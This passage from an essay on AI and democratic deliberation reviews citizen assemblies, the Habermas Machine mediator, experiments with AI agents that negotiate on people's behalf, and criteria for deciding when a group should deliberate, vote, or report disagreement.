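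Some members complained that the organisers left too little time for the environmental effects of data centres. Whoever sets an assembly's agenda has much the same power as whoever lists the options on a ballot. KNKX also had an interest in the assembly it reported on, because its journalism had helped prompt the assembly and its reporter addressed the members. Without surveys before and after, nobody can tell how far the weekends changed people's minds, though one member who described holding fairly radical views against AI reported finding common ground with AI's supporters.

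### The Habermas Machine

Assemblies are slow and small, so researchers have tried using AI to speed up the search for agreement. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes a statement that a divided group might endorse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

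1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The researchers used the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.
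5. Members rank the best drafts and write criticisms of the winner, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way.

The system still aggregates preferences, by running a simulated election among possible compromises. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that this election contributed most to its success. A designer could give minorities more say by changing the voting rule.

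The original experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, which is a modest margin, but the AI took seconds to write a statement while the mediators took minutes. Groups ended less divided than they began. The AI's first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, but the revised drafts gave minorities extra weight.

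Later critics mostly object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus conflicts with deliberation, and that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards agreement. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption, which they associate with the Habermas Machine, that disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding. They think societies function because they have ways of settling conflicts that nobody can argue away. This seems right about many moral disputes, but it doesn't defeat the case for the machine, because a mediator can help people find whatever agreement exists without assuming that they agree on everything.

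Deliberation can also produce a fluent statement that hides a dispute. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models may write polished reconciliations, or retreat to safe abstractions that leave open whose interests must give way. All 100 panel members could approve a statement that the assistant should "respect users while preventing harm", and the company still wouldn't know which requests the assistant should refuse. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites findings by Zhu and colleagues that AI-written summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. One check is to ask members to apply the agreed statement to a few hard cases and see whether their answers match.

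### AI agents that deliberate for people

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back, however fast the mediator is. One response is to have AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had an agent interview each person about a question of AI policy and then represent that person in a discussion with other agents. Another agent wrote and revised the group's policy after each round.

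The researchers began with 1,000 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. When the agents had to write a policy in words, they always agreed at the earliest possible moment and the simulated people were readily satisfied, as one would expect if the agents were settling on safe abstractions. The researchers therefore switched to having the agents divide a budget among four priorities, where more for one means less for another.

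In 5,947 of these budget discussions, they varied the agents' instructions at random. They measured a person's influence by how close the final budget $g$ came to the person's own preferred budget $b$:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{4} |b_j - g_j|.$$

Someone who wants to split the money 40, 30, 20, 10 and sees the group choose 25 for each priority gets a similarity of 80. Several things raised it:

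- telling the agent to write longer messages;
- telling it to be less cooperative;
- having it state the person's preferred figures, which helped more when it didn't exaggerate them;
- speaking later in each round;
- using Claude Opus 5 as the agent, while Mistral Large lowered it.

Telling the agent to rely on logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference. So two people with the same views and equally good arguments could get different results because one could write a better prompt or had access to a better model. If everyone learned to demand long-winded, stubborn agents, the advantage might cancel out, but the discussion would be worse. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed speaking budget but haven't tested this yet.

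In a preregistered experiment, 746 American adults each took part in three processes, in random order: speaking for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for speaking, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants rated speaking and sending an agent about equally fair.

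The researchers report that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction that people lost when they gave their views to a single AI instead of speaking. That figure matches the questionnaire people completed after each process. The same calculation gives about 58% for people's direct comparisons of the three processes and 40% for the ratings they gave along the way. Agents were clearly better than the single AI on every measure, but the size of the difference depends on what people were asked.

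Nobody in the experiment deliberated with other humans, so it can't show whether agents are a good substitute for an assembly. Participants split about evenly when asked to imagine the comparison. They also changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them, by 13.9 points against 15.4. The difference is small, but if deliberation is meant to let people reconsider, a representative who argues in their absence can deliver little more than their existing view. About 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

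Agents that interview a living person at least start from what that person says, but simulating the people as well seems a poor idea for now. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to replay a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents matched neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed, and debating didn't bring them consistently closer to the panel than thinking alone did.

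### When to talk first and when to vote

Deliberation is worth its cost when

$$p\,g - q\,h > c + d,$$

where $p$ is the chance that it improves the decision and $g$ is the resulting gain, $q$ is the chance that it makes the decision worse and $h$ is the resulting loss, $c$ is the cost of running it and $d$ is the cost of delay. Nobody can fill in these numbers precisely, but they help to sort the usual reasons for and against:

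| Feature of the decision | Favours | Why | What supports this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed camps | Talking first | Reasons may point to an option both camps accept | Argument; experiments show that views move, but not always closer |
| A group reverses the overall result | Talking first | The others may not know what the decision would cost that group | Argument |
| The winner depends on the rule | Talking first | A new option or changed ratings might win under every rule | Argument; the polls studied cycles, not clashes between rules |
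| Rights at stake | Talking first | Those affected can object before the decision | Argument |
| Effects hard to reverse | Talking first | A mistake lasts, so $g$ is large | Argument |
| An unfamiliar, technical subject | Talking first | People learn a lot, so $p$ is larger | Evidence from deliberative polls |
| Urgency | Voting now | $d$ is large | Argument |
| Low stakes | Voting now | $g$ is smaller than the cost | Arithmetic |
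| Settled views | Voting now | $p$ is small | Some evidence, from three familiar issues |

Most of these criteria, including nearly all of those specific to moral disagreement, rest on argument. No experiment has randomly assigned contested moral questions to a vote or to deliberation and compared the decisions, and it isn't obvious how researchers would score the decisions without taking a side. The arguments also differ in strength. The one about irreversible effects relies on very little moral theory, while the one about opposed camps assumes that there is an option both could accept, which isn't always true.

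People's views can also look more settled than they are. Irish politicians had long treated further talk about abortion as pointless. When deciding whether to deliberate, it may be better to ask whether people have heard the other side's best case than how firmly they hold their own view.

The panel of 100 has good reason to deliberate before voting, because one person could change the head-to-head result, urban and rural members disagree, and the winner depends on the rule. Paying all 100 members at Snohomish County's rate would cost $50,000. Even with experts and moderators added, that is a small expense for a company whose assistant has millions of users. For a question such as how formally the assistant should greet people, a quick vote and a setting that users can change would be enough.

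An urgent question may need an immediate decision as well as deliberation. If the assistant is already giving answers that could get somebody killed, the company should restrict it today, set a date for the restriction to expire, and hold the discussion before that date.

### If people still disagree

Good discussions often end in disagreement. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists several possible endings: consensus, compromise, acceptance of difference, and reasoned disagreement that participants recognise as legitimate. It also notes that a group can move from one to another. Organisers should say before the discussion starts what will happen if it ends in deadlock. But if everyone knows that deadlock preserves the current policy, those who like that policy have little reason to listen.

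The simplest fallback is to vote after the discussion. A secret ballot reduces the pressure to conform, and holding one before the discussion as well lets the organisers see what changed. They still have to choose a voting rule. Miller suggested that a deliberating group could vary the rule to suit the issue, for example by using head-to-head votes for a choice between principles and the Borda count for a list of priorities. The group should choose the rule before anyone knows which rule favours whom.

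The group could require a supermajority for changes that would be hard to undo. This requirement favours the current policy, even if it is dangerous, so the organisers could apply it only to changes that increase risk.

A provisional decision suits disputes about consequences. The company could permit the requests with limits for six months, record complaints and wrongful refusals, and then ask the same panel again. It should agree with both sides beforehand on what to measure, or each side will cite different figures. A trial is much less useful for someone who thinks the requests are wrong in themselves, because no complaint rate would change that view. It also doesn't suit cases where harm could become permanent within the six months.

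Leaving the choice to individuals works when it affects only the person choosing. Adults can decide for themselves whether their assistant swears, but the manager's hiring plan also affects the applicants. Letting localities decide is a middle option. One county can ban AI-written emails while its neighbour allows them, and both can learn from the result, but the minority in each county is still subject to the majority there, and moving away is expensive.

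Sometimes a group can only honestly report that it didn't agree. The report should give each position in words its supporters accept, the number of people who hold it, and any facts or principles that everyone shared. In Snohomish County, for instance, such a report could have set out the case for a 15% error limit beside the case for 5%. This is more useful to a council than a vague sentence that all 29 members could sign. But the report doesn't postpone the choice, because the county's software will keep running under some limit, or none, while the council reads it.
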